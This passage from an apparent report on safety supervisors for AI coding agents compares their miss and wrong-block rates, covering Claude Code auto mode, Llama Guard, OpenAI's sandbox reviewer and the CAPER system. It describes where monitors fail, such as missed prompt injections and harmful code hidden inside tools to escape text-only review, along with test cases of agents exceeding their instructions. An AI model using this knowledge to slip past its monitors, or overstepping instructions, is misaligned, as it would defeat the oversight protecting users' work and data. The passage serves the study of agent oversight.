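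The 17 percent miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

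### Moving the threshold

A risk classifier blocks every action that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Claude Code's two checks involve the same tradeoff, because the careful check allows many actions that the fast check flagged.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 dangerous ones. At the measured rates, the fast check alone would block 850 harmless actions and miss fewer than one dangerous action on average. With both checks, the system would block 40 harmless actions and miss about 1.7 dangerous ones. Adding the careful check prevents 810 wrong blocks but adds 1.04 misses, which is about 780 fewer wrong blocks per additional miss. If a wrong block wastes one minute, the careful check is worthwhile only if the average miss does less damage than 13 hours of lost work, and deleting a production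 database could easily do more.

Adding a second reviewer can also make a supervisor too strict. In another of Jing and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one of 1,215 requests. Requiring a second model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, to agree removed that error but blocked 171 legitimate requests. A supervisor can also block actions without judging them. With one output format, a smaller model gave no usable decision in about three-quarters of cases, and the system treated each as a block.

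The trade-off between catching violations and blocking harmless cases also depends on the kind of danger. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 caught 85 percent of a hand-picked set of violations but only 54 percent of prompt injections, while wrongly blocking about 10 percent of harmless cases in both tests.

### Newer results from deployed systems

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval. The company hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Their rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

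The 11 percent of commands that auto mode missed is not directly comparable with the earlier 17 percent, because the figures come from different sets of dangerous actions. On a third set, artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic reduced the classifier's miss rate from 12 to 7 percent by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The announcement does not give a new rate of wrong blocks.

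OpenAI's reviewer examines only actions that would leave a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of these actions in internal use and caught 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. When the reviewer blocked an action, the agent found an acceptable alternative more than half the time.

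### Checking the effects of a command

CAPER, a system by Wu and colleagues, gives the supervisor better information by running a command before deciding whether to allow it. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs the command with the network disconnected, and records which files the command read or changed. A language model then compares these effects with the user's request. CAPER keeps the changes if the model approves them. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent a reason.

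In one case, the user asked the agent to publish a project with a supplied tool, but the tool also overwrote a source file. CAPER undid the damage and explained the problem, and the agent then copied the files itself.

The researchers tested 102 tasks with harmful code hidden inside a tool, and 102 harmless twins with the same request and command.

| Supervisor | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
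|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 17.6% | None |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| CAPER's model, reading only the conversation and command | 17.6% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Same, with its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| CAPER, with observed effects | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Without the observed effects, CAPER's model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the harmless twins. The test favors CAPER because the researchers designed it to hide the danger from supervisors that read only text. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the auto mode result does not measure the version Anthropic deploys.

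On a more varied set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7 percent without a supervisor to 14.8 percent with auto mode and 6.7 percent with CAPER. Safe completion also fell, from 57.4 percent to 44.0 percent with auto mode and 48.6 percent with CAPER, as the agent more often declined a task or stopped to ask the user.

CAPER typically took about 3 seconds to reach a decision, plus half a second to run an allowed command in isolation. It can undo changes only inside the saved workspace. A payment or an email cannot be taken back, so a supervisor still has to judge those actions before they happen.
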